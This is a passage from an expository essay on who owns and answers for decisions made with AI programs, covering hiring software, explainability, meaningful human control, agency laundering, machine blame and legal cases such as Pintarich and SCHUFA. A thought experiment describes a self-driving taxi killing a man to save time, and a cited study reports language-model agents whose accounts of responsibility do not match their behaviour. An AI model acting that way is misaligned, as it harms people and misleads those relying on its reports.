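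An explanation of the recommendation could change this. If it showed that April's race and sex had lowered her score, Herbert would know what he was doing. A real explanation might instead list her college, her hobbies and her postcode. Even then, he might recognise a historically Black college and a mostly Black neighbourhood, and check how the program ranks similar applicants. If he saw the list, understood the danger and did nothing, he could no longer claim that he didn't know.

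Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, is less forgiving of people who rely on opaque programs. In one of her examples, a person has to decide whether to adopt an animal she cannot see, with only a program's estimate of how likely it is to be a dog. The program has a high reported success rate, but it recognises wolves by the snow in the background of their pictures, so a wolf photographed on grass might pass for a dog. Babushkina argues that anyone in this position has to consider whether the estimate is a good reason to believe anything. Unless someone has deceived or forced them, they may be to blame if their grasp of the facts gets worse, because they are free to look for more information. This seems fair to a recruiter who never asks what an accreditation covers, but harsh on Herbert, who had good grounds for trusting the program and no obvious way to find the bias.

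In a second version of the case, Herbert reads the ten best applications himself and puts April in his top three. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. The program leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so Baum and colleagues think his decision will be arbitrary whether he keeps her or drops her. Even if he wanted to harm the company by hiring the wrong person, he wouldn't know whom to choose.

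They conclude that unexplained recommendations create a dilemma. A recommendation is pointless if it matches Herbert's own judgement, but if it conflicts with his judgement and his own reasons are inconclusive, he cannot resolve the conflict and so cannot be responsible for the result.

The first half of the dilemma is unconvincing, because a second opinion that agrees with one's own can justify more confidence. Baum and colleagues accept an exception to the second half as well. Herbert could sensibly defer to the program without knowing its reasons if it had a much better record than he did. But they point out that such records are hard to establish in hiring, where it is often unclear whether anyone chose the best applicant. A good record would also do little to help Herbert when April asks why he turned her down. Kozlovski says that without the program's reasons, Herbert is effectively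 a messenger delivering its verdict.

### What explanations leave out

The information Herbert needs depends on why he and the program disagree. Zeiser, following Baum and colleagues, distinguishes between kinds of disagreement. In a disagreement of fact, Herbert believes that April has more relevant experience than the other applicants, while the program's data indicate that she has less. If an explanation includes her lack of experience, he can check her CV to find out whether he or the program is wrong.

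In a disagreement of relation, Herbert and the program have the same facts but differ over what those facts count for. Suppose that April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The program gives her no credit for the degree and also marks her down for the bribe, as a sign of poor integrity. Herbert, who in this version has low moral standards, agrees that the degree counts for nothing. But he counts the bribe in her favour because it shows that she comes from a rich and well-connected family. Checking every fact on her CV would not resolve their disagreement. If Herbert knows how the program treated the bribe, he can overrule the program or change his mind, and Baum and colleagues would hold him responsible in either case.

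Few explanations are this informative. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of explanation that developers commonly add to opaque programs. One identifies the piece of information that most affected the result. The other, a counterfactual, describes a similar case that would have had a different result.

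LIME, a well-known method of the first kind, builds a simpler model that behaves like the complicated model on cases close to the one in question, then shows which information mattered most in the simpler model. It can be very good at exposing mistakes based on obviously irrelevant information. For example, it might reveal that a program classified an animal as a wolf because there was snow in the picture.

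It is less helpful when the information is relevant and the dispute is about how much it should count. Suppose two applicants reach the final stage for a job, and a program gives each marks out of 10 for experience and promise. It multiplies the experience mark by 0.6 and the promise mark by 0.4, then adds the results.

| | Experience | Promise | Points from experience | Points from promise | Total |
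|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 9 | 5 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Second applicant | 6 | 9 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

The first kind of explanation would be that experience gave the first applicant a lead of 1.8 points and promise reduced it by 1.6. A counterfactual explanation would be that the second applicant would have won with 6.4 for experience instead of 6. Both are accurate, and the recruiter could use them to check the marks. But neither gives her a reason to think a point for experience should be worth 1.5 times as much as a point for promise.

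The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* sets out a standard distinction between normative reasons, which favour an action, motivating reasons, for which someone acts, and facts that explain an action without doing either. Someone who eats spinach because she wrongly believes it is a good source of iron has a motivating reason, but its supposed iron content is not a normative reason. Baum and colleagues extend the idea to software by treating the information that produces a recommendation as the program's motivating reasons, without supposing that the program is aware of anything. Even a perfect explanation would then reveal only what produced the recommendation. It would not settle whether experience deserves so much weight, which depends on things like the demands of the job and the value of giving newcomers a chance.

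Baum and colleagues leave that judgement to Herbert. They think the point of an explanation is to let him check whether the program's reasons are good, and they want it to state how strongly and in what way each fact counted. A counterfactual does not do this. If Herbert learns that the program would have recommended April had her mother not bribed Yale, he still can't tell whether the bribe cancelled the value of April's degree, counted against April or did both. He thinks it should cancel the degree's value but not count against her.

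They admit that nobody yet knows how best to produce such explanations. Kozlovski doubts that it is always possible, because a program may use thousands of variables that each make a tiny difference, and singling out three or four could be misleading.

Lima and colleagues add that explanations can lead people to blame the wrong person. If a rejected applicant learns that two more years' experience would have got her the job, she may seem responsible for the outcome, even though she had no say in how much two years should count and may have had no chance to get them.

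### Meaningful human control

Another approach is to ask whether people have enough control over the whole system of software, users and rules. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the political debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners adopted it without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They begin by arguing that human presence is not enough, since someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but has hardly any control over it.

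Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. The process becomes her own when she takes responsibility for it. For instance, a man who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these two requirements into conditions that a system has to meet.

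The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A thermometer tracks the temperature because its reading would be different if the room were warmer. Similarly, if a commander does not want to use a weapon near children, the weapon must be able to detect children and not fire when they are there. Herbert's program fails this test because its recommendation could have been different if April had been a White man with the same CV, although no relevant reason would have changed.

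The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold her responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the army's responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility for using it but overestimate what it can do. No one has both kinds of understanding, so there is a responsibility gap.

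The same thing could easily happen in hiring. A software company might know that its program only predicts who would have been promoted in the past, but consider each hire the client's responsibility. Herbert might accept that responsibility but believe the program measures ability. Training him, or designing the program so that he can check what it measures, could close this gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think designers have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy.

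Control of this kind does not guarantee good decisions. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack, she has meaningful control over it and is guilty of a crime. Such control also does not guarantee that the decision belongs to the person who formally makes it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a system should track. The reasons may be those of its designers, its users or the legislators who regulate it. This is sensible for a driverless car, which should follow the traffic laws even if its passenger would rather it didn't.

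But suppose a hiring program faithfully applies a head-office policy, and a director there understands the program and accepts responsibility for what it does. Both conditions seem to be met, even if Herbert has never heard of the policy. The company would have meaningful human control over its hiring, yet Herbert's decisions would not express his values.

### Good reasons and the user's own reasons

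The tracking condition is also unclear about which of a person's reasons matter. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange a driver's reasons on a scale from most immediate to most remote. A driver may steer right because she intends to leave the motorway, because she plans to go home, or because she wants to be rested and do well at work the next day. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, objects that these are all motivating reasons, and that people can be wrong about what they have reason to do.

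Veluwenkamp argues that a system must track normative reasons rather than motivating ones. A drug addict with irresistible cravings acts on her motivating reasons every time she takes the drug, because she wants a high and believes the drug will provide one. Yet theories like Fischer and Ravizza's imply that she is not in control, because she can't respond to her good reasons to stop. Veluwenkamp concludes that if meaningful human control gets its appeal from these theories, it must also be about responding to good reasons.

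Kozlovski accepts the argument in some cases but thinks it goes too far in others. A driverless car should probably refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. But if a gambler asks it to take him to a casino, where he means to gamble away his child's college fund, it is far from clear that the car should refuse, even though he has very good reasons not to go. Some researchers propose deciding in advance which moral considerations a system may take into account, so that the car would avoid flower beds but would not refuse a trip because of its destination.

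In hiring, whose decision it is can depend on whether a program tracks a person's actual reasons or good reasons. If a program tracked Herbert's actual reasons, including his liking for well-connected families, the resulting hires would express his values but might be bad hires. If it tracked good reasons, it would give no credit for bribery, which would improve the hires but make them less his own. A company would be entitled to prefer the second program, but it couldn't claim that the program's recommendations expressed what Herbert cares about.

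Veluwenkamp finds a further problem with using tracking to identify who is responsible. According to classical utilitarians, everyone has a moral reason to do whatever produces the most happiness, so a reason for the designer is equally a reason for the user. If that is true, we cannot tell who controls a system from the fact that it tracks good reasons. He finds it most plausible to let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible. But tracing requires only that someone understands the system and her own responsibility for it, so it does not establish that a decision expresses the values of the person who makes it.

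### When reasons do not settle the choice

These accounts of control require a system to weigh the relevant reasons and act on the result. Kozlovski's point that reasons often don't single out a best option is also a difficulty for them. He cites what Joseph Raz called the "basic belief", that most of the time people have several options, any of which they could reasonably choose or reject.

Raz, who gave the example of choosing between law and the clarinet, called two options incommensurate if neither is better and they are not equally good. Options can still be comparable when there is no unit in which to measure them. As Kozlovski points out, there is no unit of justice, but a policy of rejecting immigrants because of their names is plainly less just than a system of fair quotas.

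Ruth Chang gives a different account of these cases in *Hard Choices* (2017). She argues that the options in a hard choice are "on a par", which she regards as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. The options can therefore still be compared, and the difficulty does not come from ignorance. According to Kozlovski, she thinks that committing to one option gives a person a new reason to choose it.

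Other philosophers attribute these cases to vagueness. A phrase like "the better applicant" may have several legitimate meanings, and someone has to pick one, more or less arbitrarily, before the question has an answer. On either view, weighing the reasons more carefully would not show which option is better.

Kozlovski grants that an explanation may still be good enough for accountability, where the main aim is to rule out decisions based on clearly bad reasons. He thinks answerability and attributability require more, as in the case of the organ. In a simpler example, a program recommends a banana over a pear because the banana is creamy, but also counts the pear's sweetness as a good reason to choose the pear. The user still doesn't know why he shouldn't have the pear.

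A person who chose the banana unaided might not have an answer either. If the two fruits really are on a par, nobody can truthfully say that one was better. The objection therefore seems weaker as a complaint about justification, since people cannot provide that justification either. It is stronger as a complaint about ownership, because a person cannot commit herself to one of two options without knowing that the choice was open.

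### Weights in place of a commitment

The two finalists show how this could happen. With weights of 0.6 for experience and 0.4 for promise, the first applicant wins by 7.4 to 7.2. With equal weights, the second wins by 7.5 to 7.0. If *w* is the weight on experience and 1 − *w* the weight on promise, the totals are

first applicant: 9*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + 4*w*

second applicant: 6*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 3*w*

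These are equal when *w* is 4/7, or about 57%. Anyone who gives experience more weight than that should hire the first applicant, and anyone who gives it less should hire the second.

Suppose the needs of the job justify a weight somewhere between 50% and 60% but nothing more exact, so the reasons leave the choice between the applicants open. A recruiter without a program who chose the second applicant might be committing herself to giving people a chance to grow, and that commitment could guide her when she trains the new employee or fills the next vacancy. A recruiter with the program sees only that the first applicant is 0.2 points ahead. That lead exists only because somebody set the weight at 60%, perhaps because it was a round number, but it looks like a narrow win on merit.

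The program cannot show that the choice is open, because it gives each applicant a single total. Either one total is higher or the two are equal, and being equal is not the same as being on a par. At a weight of 4/7, the applicants would tie, and raising the first applicant's experience mark from 9 to 9.1 would break the tie. But a recruiter who was torn between them would probably still be torn after that change.

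Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that the problem extends to AI agents that pursue several objectives by optimisation, and that these agents cannot identify incommensurable options. The problem is not easy to fix. A program could skip the weights and flag every pair in which neither applicant scores higher on both marks, but this would flag far too many pairs. Choosing between an applicant with marks of 9 and 5 and another with marks of 3 and 5.1 would count as a hard choice, though almost no one would hesitate.

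Chang nevertheless thinks that designers should teach AI systems to recognise hard choices and hand them to people. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she accepts that this will be expensive but considers it necessary, because ranking options that are on a par distorts their value. A simple version for hiring would try every weight between 50% and 60%. If the same applicant always won, the program would recommend her, and if the winner changed, it would present both applicants without ranking them. Someone would still have to choose the range, which is a value judgement, but the recruiter could see the range and widen it if she disagreed.

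The difference matters more when many employers use the same program. If a hundred recruiters chose between two applicants like these, some would commit themselves to experience and others to promise, and each could be reasonable. If all hundred followed a program that gave experience a weight of 60%, the more experienced applicant would get the job every time.

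## Whether the decision belongs to the designers, the organisation or the machine

Those hundred hires would all reflect the same preference for experience, even if most of the recruiters did not share it. The preference might then belong to the program's designers, the company that used the program, or even the program itself.

We can ask three questions about each candidate: did it hold the value behind the decision, could it defend that value, and could it have changed it? The first reflects Watson's idea that a decision is someone's own if it expresses what she values, and the second reflects his point that standing for something includes being ready to defend it. The third helps to show whether the decision depended on the candidate's values or merely happened to match them. For Susan, the answer to all three is no. She would have given experience half the weight her program gave it,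 and although she could reject a recommendation, she could not easily change the weights.

### The designers

Suppose a dermatologist at a software company set the 5% threshold for removing moles because she thought missing a cancer was much worse than operating needlessly. She held that value, could defend it to a patient and could have chosen another threshold, so the program's weighing of those risks was hers.

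Software rarely has such a clear author. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) returns to a warning that co-author Helen Nissenbaum gave in 1996. She feared that as computers spread, fewer people would answer for harm they were to blame for, and gave four reasons. So many people contribute to a program that it is hard to tell who caused a failure. Programmers treat errors as "bugs" that nobody can avoid. People blame the computer. Software companies own their products but disclaim liability for them in the terms of service.

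The first of these is the problem of many hands, which Nissenbaum found at four levels. No one in a software company is responsible for every decision about a product, separate teams write its parts, the parts depend on other programs, and the fault may lie in the hardware. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). Machine learning involves even more hands. As Cooper and colleagues point out, one group may define the task, another train the model and a third monitor it, and they may all start from a general-purpose model that a different company built.

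Nissenbaum was concerned with harm, but many hands can also produce a value judgement that nobody made. Suppose one team marks applicants for experience and uses the whole range from 0 to 10. A second team marks them for promise and gives nearly everyone between 5 and 7. A third team, trying to be neutral, gives each mark a weight of one half. Differences in experience can then change an applicant's total by up to 5 points, while differences in promise usually change it by at most 1. The program therefore strongly favours experience, although nobody on any of the teams wanted it to.

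An investigator could identify everyone who contributed to the program and still find no one who held the preference, whereas investigators of the Therac-25 might at least hope to find the people at fault. Someone may still have had a duty to look for the preference. Buddeberg (2026) argues in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that people share a responsibility to keep examining such systems, and the norms that govern them, together with those affected. That responsibility is a reason to test the program, but it doesn't make the preference anyone's considered view.

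Blaming bugs can also hide a value judgement. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy, as its developers promised. The developers can rightly say that they expected about 60 mistakes in 1,000 photographs. But those could be 5 missed cancers and 55 false alarms, or 15 missed cancers and 45 false alarms, depending partly on the threshold. A developer who left the threshold at its default of 50% treated the two errors as equally bad, and could have changed it, but may never have made that judgement.

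Even the dermatologist who deliberately chose her threshold did so before any patient arrived. She never met the frail 90-year-old for whom surgery was unusually dangerous, so she could not decide whether to make an exception. Her position resembles that of a legislator who votes for a minimum sentence. The sentence a judge later passes on a burglar reflects the legislator's values, but it would be odd to say that the legislator sentenced the burglar. In the same way, a designer's values can shape a decision that the designer did not make. The UK's data protection regulator draws a similar distinction between building a system and being involved in its decisions.

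### Organisations with values of their own

A company can outlast the teams that built or bought its software, and it usually has more power over the weights than any of its employees. List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that well-organised groups such as companies, courts and universities can be agents in their own right. By his definition, an agent has something like beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, and can act on both. Economists explain what firms do by attributing beliefs and goals to them. List thinks that if we cannot explain a group's behaviour any other way, we have a provisional reason to accept that the group really has them. A crowd of pedestrians is not an agent in this sense, because treating it as one does not help explain what it does.

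List answers the objection that a company's values are only those of the people who run it by arguing that a group's attitudes can depend on its members' attitudes in complicated ways, and that in extreme cases no member shares the group's view. In a hypothetical example, a board of three directors agrees that the company should put experience first if and only if three claims are true, and the directors vote on each claim separately.

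| | Quick results matter more than long-term potential | Training people is not the company's job | The company owes beginners no special chance | Experience should come first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The board | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes, since all three claims passed |

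Each director rejects one of the claims and therefore thinks that experience should not come first. In a direct vote, the board would have unanimously rejected putting experience first. But the policy it adopted does put experience first, and if the board then orders a program that gives experience a weight of 60%, every hire will follow a preference that no director has.

The company does fairly well on the three questions. The policy can guide its hiring long after the directors retire, which is a reason to say the company holds the value. The company can defend the policy by citing the three claims, although any director who did so would have to add that he disagreed with one of them. The board can change the policy by reversing a single vote.

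Not everyone accepts that groups are agents. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether group agents exist, and contrasts the theory List developed with Philip Pettit with an evolutionary account of how individuals come to coordinate their intentions. A sceptic could say that the board's preference is just a by-product of its voting procedure. Still, a rejected newcomer who wanted to challenge that preference would have to challenge the policy rather than argue with individual directors, who all agree with her already.

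List considers a group agent responsible only if it has the usual knowledge and control and can also make moral judgements about its choices and act on them. Many companies have ethics committees and compliance departments for such purposes. His main example of a company that escaped responsibility is the owner of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List would hold the company itself responsible, along with any employees who knowingly carried out, authorised or designed what it did.

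A company that buys the cheapest ranking program without asking about its weights is more like Susan than like the company whose directors voted, because it has no view on how much experience should count and could not defend the program's weighting. But unlike Susan, it could have questioned the vendor or bought something else, which may be a good reason to blame it. Its hires don't reflect a preference for experience, although they may show how little the company cared about the question.

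### Agency laundering

Some organisations do hold the value and use a tool to hide it. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, introduce the idea with the example of a university department head who wants to abolish a subject called phlogiston studies. She has the authority to do it herself but wants to avoid a row, so she appoints a committee she knows will vote to abolish it. When the subject's supporters complain, she tells them it was the committee's decision.

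Rubel and colleagues define agency laundering by five conditions. A person or organisation launders its agency if:

1. it is morally responsible for some matter;
2. it gives another person, process or tool a causal role in that matter;
3. it presents this person, process or tool as having some morally relevant merit, such as neutrality or reliability;
4. in doing so, it obscures its own causal role;
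5. as a result, it fails to give an adequate account of what happened.

The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. A head of department who appointed a committee because she believed in democracy might still know how it would vote. But she would only have to account for appointing it, and she could do so by giving her real reason.

Their clearest public example comes from Houston, where the school district set out in 2012 to dismiss its least effective teachers. It used a company's secret formula to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test results, and in the first three years it removed between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective. The teachers could not check their scores. The district also refused to correct mistakes, saying that changing one score would mean paying to analyse the whole district again and might alter everyone else's.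 A court agreed with the teachers that this violated their right to due process. The district had defended the formula as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but Rubel and colleagues point out that pupils can progress, or fail to, for reasons that have little to do with their teacher.

Using software to influence people is not laundering if the organisation is open about it. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the taxi company Uber is not laundering when its app reminds drivers that they are close to their earnings target, because the company's purpose is obvious. They do find laundering in its forecasts of higher fares at busy times, which attract extra drivers and so help to bring fares back down. When Uber's chief executive said of these fares that "the market is setting the price", he left out the company's part in setting up the system and attracting the drivers.

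Laundering does not require an intention to deceive, so the definition covers both the scheming head of department and an organisation that sincerely trusts a bad formula. The difference matters for attributability. The head of department wanted to abolish phlogiston studies, and the decision was hers throughout. The Houston district presumably did not want to dismiss good teachers who had bad scores. It was answerable for those dismissals because it chose the formula, but they did not express its values as the abolition expressed hers.

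Rubel and colleagues add that claiming a responsibility gap can itself be a form of laundering. A toy manufacturer whose robot injures a child might argue that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, and so divert attention from the company's decision to sell the toy without testing it properly.

### The machine

Blaming the computer was another of Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability. Cooper and colleagues report that she compared it to blaming the bullet for a shooting. According to Buddeberg, most philosophers agree with her that machines cannot be responsible, because machines lack freedom and cannot act for reasons.

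Altehenger and colleagues disagree, but only about attributability. They argue that it can be fitting to call a machine ruthless for what it does and to disapprove of it. This kind of blame involves no anger and does not imply that the machine deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation.

In one thought experiment, Travis is a taxi driver who cares only about profit. In a dark, narrow lane he sees a man lying in the road. Stopping would delay him and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the goal of maximising profit, does the same thing for what seem to be the same reasons. If Travis is to blame because he is indifferent to the man's life, it is hard to see why Tesber is not to blame too.

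Altehenger and colleagues answer the natural objection that a car can be indifferent only metaphorically. They use a theory by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, on which caring about something means desiring it for its own sake. Of the four leading theories of desire they consider, three imply that a machine like Tesber can have desires, for instance because it tends to do whatever it represents as profitable. The fourth identifies desires with dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure, and Altehenger and colleagues say only that it does not rule out machine desires.

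Tesber's lack of a desire to avoid killing people must also explain what it did. We can explain a failed harvest by the lack of rain, because it might easily have rained, but not by the failure of aliens to bring eternal life to Earth, because that could not easily have happened. Tesber's programmers could easily have given it the desire it lacked. A dog could not easily have had such a sophisticated desire, so Altehenger and colleagues think their theory does not make dogs blameworthy.

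Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that engineers choose a robot's goals, so the robot is like a manipulated person. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis would be ruthless even if evil neuroscientists had made him so, though that history might make it unfair to punish him. This is much like what Watson says about Robert Harris, and it seems right if Tesber has anything that deserves to be called ruthlessness. Whether Tesber does depends on the theory of caring. Other philosophers think that caring requires emotions or moral judgements, and Altehenger and colleagues do not claim that machines have either. They also accept that some readers will find their conclusion implausible enough to reject the theory of blame or the theories of desire that led to it.

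Even if the argument is right about Tesber, it does not extend easily to the software that advises Susan. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, to desire something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward. A ranking program with fixed weights no longer learns from rewards, and it only adds up marks, doing nothing to get experienced people hired. Tesber itself perhaps held the value but, as described, could not defend it. To show that Tesber could have changed the value, the argument relies on the fact that the programmers could easily have changed it, which is also a good reason to consider the programmers' part in the decision.

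List thinks a machine could in principle do better. If a company can make moral judgements and respond to criticism, he sees no reason why a machine made of electronic hardware could not, though he did not claim in 2021 that any existing machine could. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they, or their legal representatives, were fit to be held responsible. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring moral machines is too onerous, because they are technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that companies differ too much from machines to serve as a model. One difference, as the example of the board shows, is that a company has people who can understand a complaint about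 its policy and vote again.

### People and machines together

The decision may not have a single owner. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that automated cars and military robots act in collaboration with the people who start, supervise and manage them, rather than on their own, and that there is therefore less reason to worry about responsibility gaps. *Instrumental Robots* quotes his definition of supervised agency as pursuing a goal according to rules while some authority can step in and stop it. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that several people may be involved without obviously collaborating. A car's owner and its programmers, for example, may never have met.

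Nyholm's account is a good guide to who should answer for a machine, but a person can supervise a choice without sharing the values behind it. The bank manager had to answer for the loan officer's refusal, even though it reflected the officer's priorities. If a program replaced the officer, the manager's role would be the same, but the refusal might not reflect anyone's priorities.

Agents built on language models complicate this question. A typical agent is a program that sends instructions to a language model, often run by another company, and uses tools such as a booking service to carry out what the model suggests. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the chain of causes through these parts and holds the coordinating program responsible for accepting the model's suggestions, because the program comes later in the chain and has to approve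 them. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) starts from the law on people who act for others. It reports a proposal to identify the person an AI agent acts for by how involved she is, whether she supervises the agent and whether she can control it directly. Both approaches show who could have stopped an action, but that is not enough to show whose values the action expressed.

Unlike a ranking program, a language model can produce a fluent defence of its choice. If it were asked why it chose the veteran, its explanation of the value of experience might be better than Susan's. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that this makes the choice the model's own. A language model calculates probabilities for what to write next and uses them to pick the text partly at random. Keshet argues that neither the calculation nor the randomness amounts to a commitment.

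*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this caution. In its experiment, language-model agents given different attitudes to risk worked in pairs on a repeated task that people had done in an earlier study. Like people, the agents moved towards their partners' choices. But how they assigned responsibility for the results had little connection with how they compromised. An agent's account of who was responsible was therefore a poor guide to what it would do next, whereas we expect someone who defends a value to act on it.

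If the agent does not own the choice, the person it acts for still might. Constantinescu sets out four conditions under which people can be responsible for what their AI avatars do. They concern how well the person understands the avatar, how far its makers have adapted the language model to her, whether she can veto what it does, and whether she controls the outcome. The first two come close to Zeiser's conditions for owning a decision. A veto is less useful without that understanding. If an agent sends Susan only the name of the veteran, she can refuse to hire him, but she cannot tell that by her own standards she should.

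## What the law counts as a decision and as human involvement

Susan's power to refuse the veteran could matter a great deal in law, even if she never learned what the program gave weight to. Courts and regulators seldom need to know whether a decision expressed someone's values. Some legal rules depend on authorship (whether a person actually reached the conclusion), while others depend on influence (how far a person or a program affected the outcome) or liability (who has to pay or put things right). The answer to "who decided?" can therefore differ between rules applied to the same facts.

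### An unread tax letter

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a letter that nobody at the tax office had read. Joseph Pintarich had filed several tax returns late, and in November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told him that he owed $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, an official in Hobart, took on the request and discussed it with Pintarich and the accountant.

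On 8 December Celantano keyed details into a template for bulk letters. The system produced a letter to Pintarich and sent it without Celantano seeing it. The letter stated that the office would accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this "payout figure" included interest. The sum was about $318,000 less than Pintarich owed. His bank lent him the money in reliance on the letter, and he paid in full on the last day allowed. The office later said it had sent the letter in error, and it eventually agreed to cancel only a very small part of the interest.

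Pintarich argued that the office could not do this, because the letter was a decision to cancel the interest and the office could not decide the matter twice. Celantano testified that he had never made such a decision. He wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel so large an amount, and he could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter.

Two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with Pintarich about what the letter meant but ruled against him. They held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but no one had reached a conclusion about the interest. Celantano had only decided to give Pintarich more time to pay his tax, which the judges treated as a separate question.

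They took this test from a case about a refugee tribunal. In that case the tribunal member had certainly made up his mind, and the dispute was over whether his decision became final when he signed it and handed it to the staff. Moshinsky and Derrington accepted that the test might not suit every issue. They also accepted that the result might seem unfair to Pintarich, but thought such mix-ups would not happen very often.

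Justice Kerr dissented. He would have considered whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand his act as a decision. On that approach, Celantano had made a decision. He had the authority, the request was his to deal with, and he meant to send a letter about it. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. A court order is likewise still a decision even if it doesn't say what the judge intended.

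Kerr also doubted that such cases would be rare. Government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and he thought the expectation that a human mental process comes before a decision might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

Kerr's approach seems better for people who have to rely on official letters, including Pintarich's bank. But some of the unfairness came from the way Pintarich's lawyers ran the case. They could have argued that the letter created a contract, or that the office could not go back on a statement he had relied on. Either argument might have protected him without treating the letter as a decision. They raised these arguments only after the judges mentioned them at the appeal hearing, which all three judges agreed was too late.

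The majority's test is about authorship, but it requires much less than Watson's attributability. Suppose the system had shown Celantano a score for how much Pintarich deserved relief, and he had cancelled the interest because the score was high. He would have made a decision under the majority's test, because he would have reached a conclusion and expressed it, whatever factors the score gave weight to. Kerr's approach is closer to traceability. It depends on how the act looks from outside and on who had authority to perform it, so it would not reveal the weighting either.

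If a decision requires an official to reach a conclusion, a fully automated system cannot make one unless legislation provides for it. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins 2018) cites a July 2017 count of 29 Australian provisions, covering 11 federal agencies, that authorise computers to make decisions on behalf of the responsible officer. These provisions give the computer's output the legal force of a decision, but they do not make the officer its author.

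The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, so the majority's ruling stood. Huggins calls this a missed opportunity and argues that the legal idea of a decision should change to match how agencies now work. But the majority's test does not always favour the government. If the letter had refused Pintarich's request instead of seeming to grant it, he could have replied that nobody had decided it yet.

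### A credit score as a decision

European law is more concerned with the effect on the person. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

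In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU had to decide whether a credit score could be a decision of this kind. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

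The court rejected this last argument in three steps. First, the word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include the result of calculating the probability that someone will repay. Second, SCHUFA's calculation was automated. Third, the score affected OQ significantly, because lenders "draw strongly" on such scores. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse almost all consumer loan applications when the applicant's score is inadequate. So when a score plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

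The court was also worried about a gap in the law. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide this information, and the bank generally could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score. Counting the score as a decision puts the duty on SCHUFA, which has the information.

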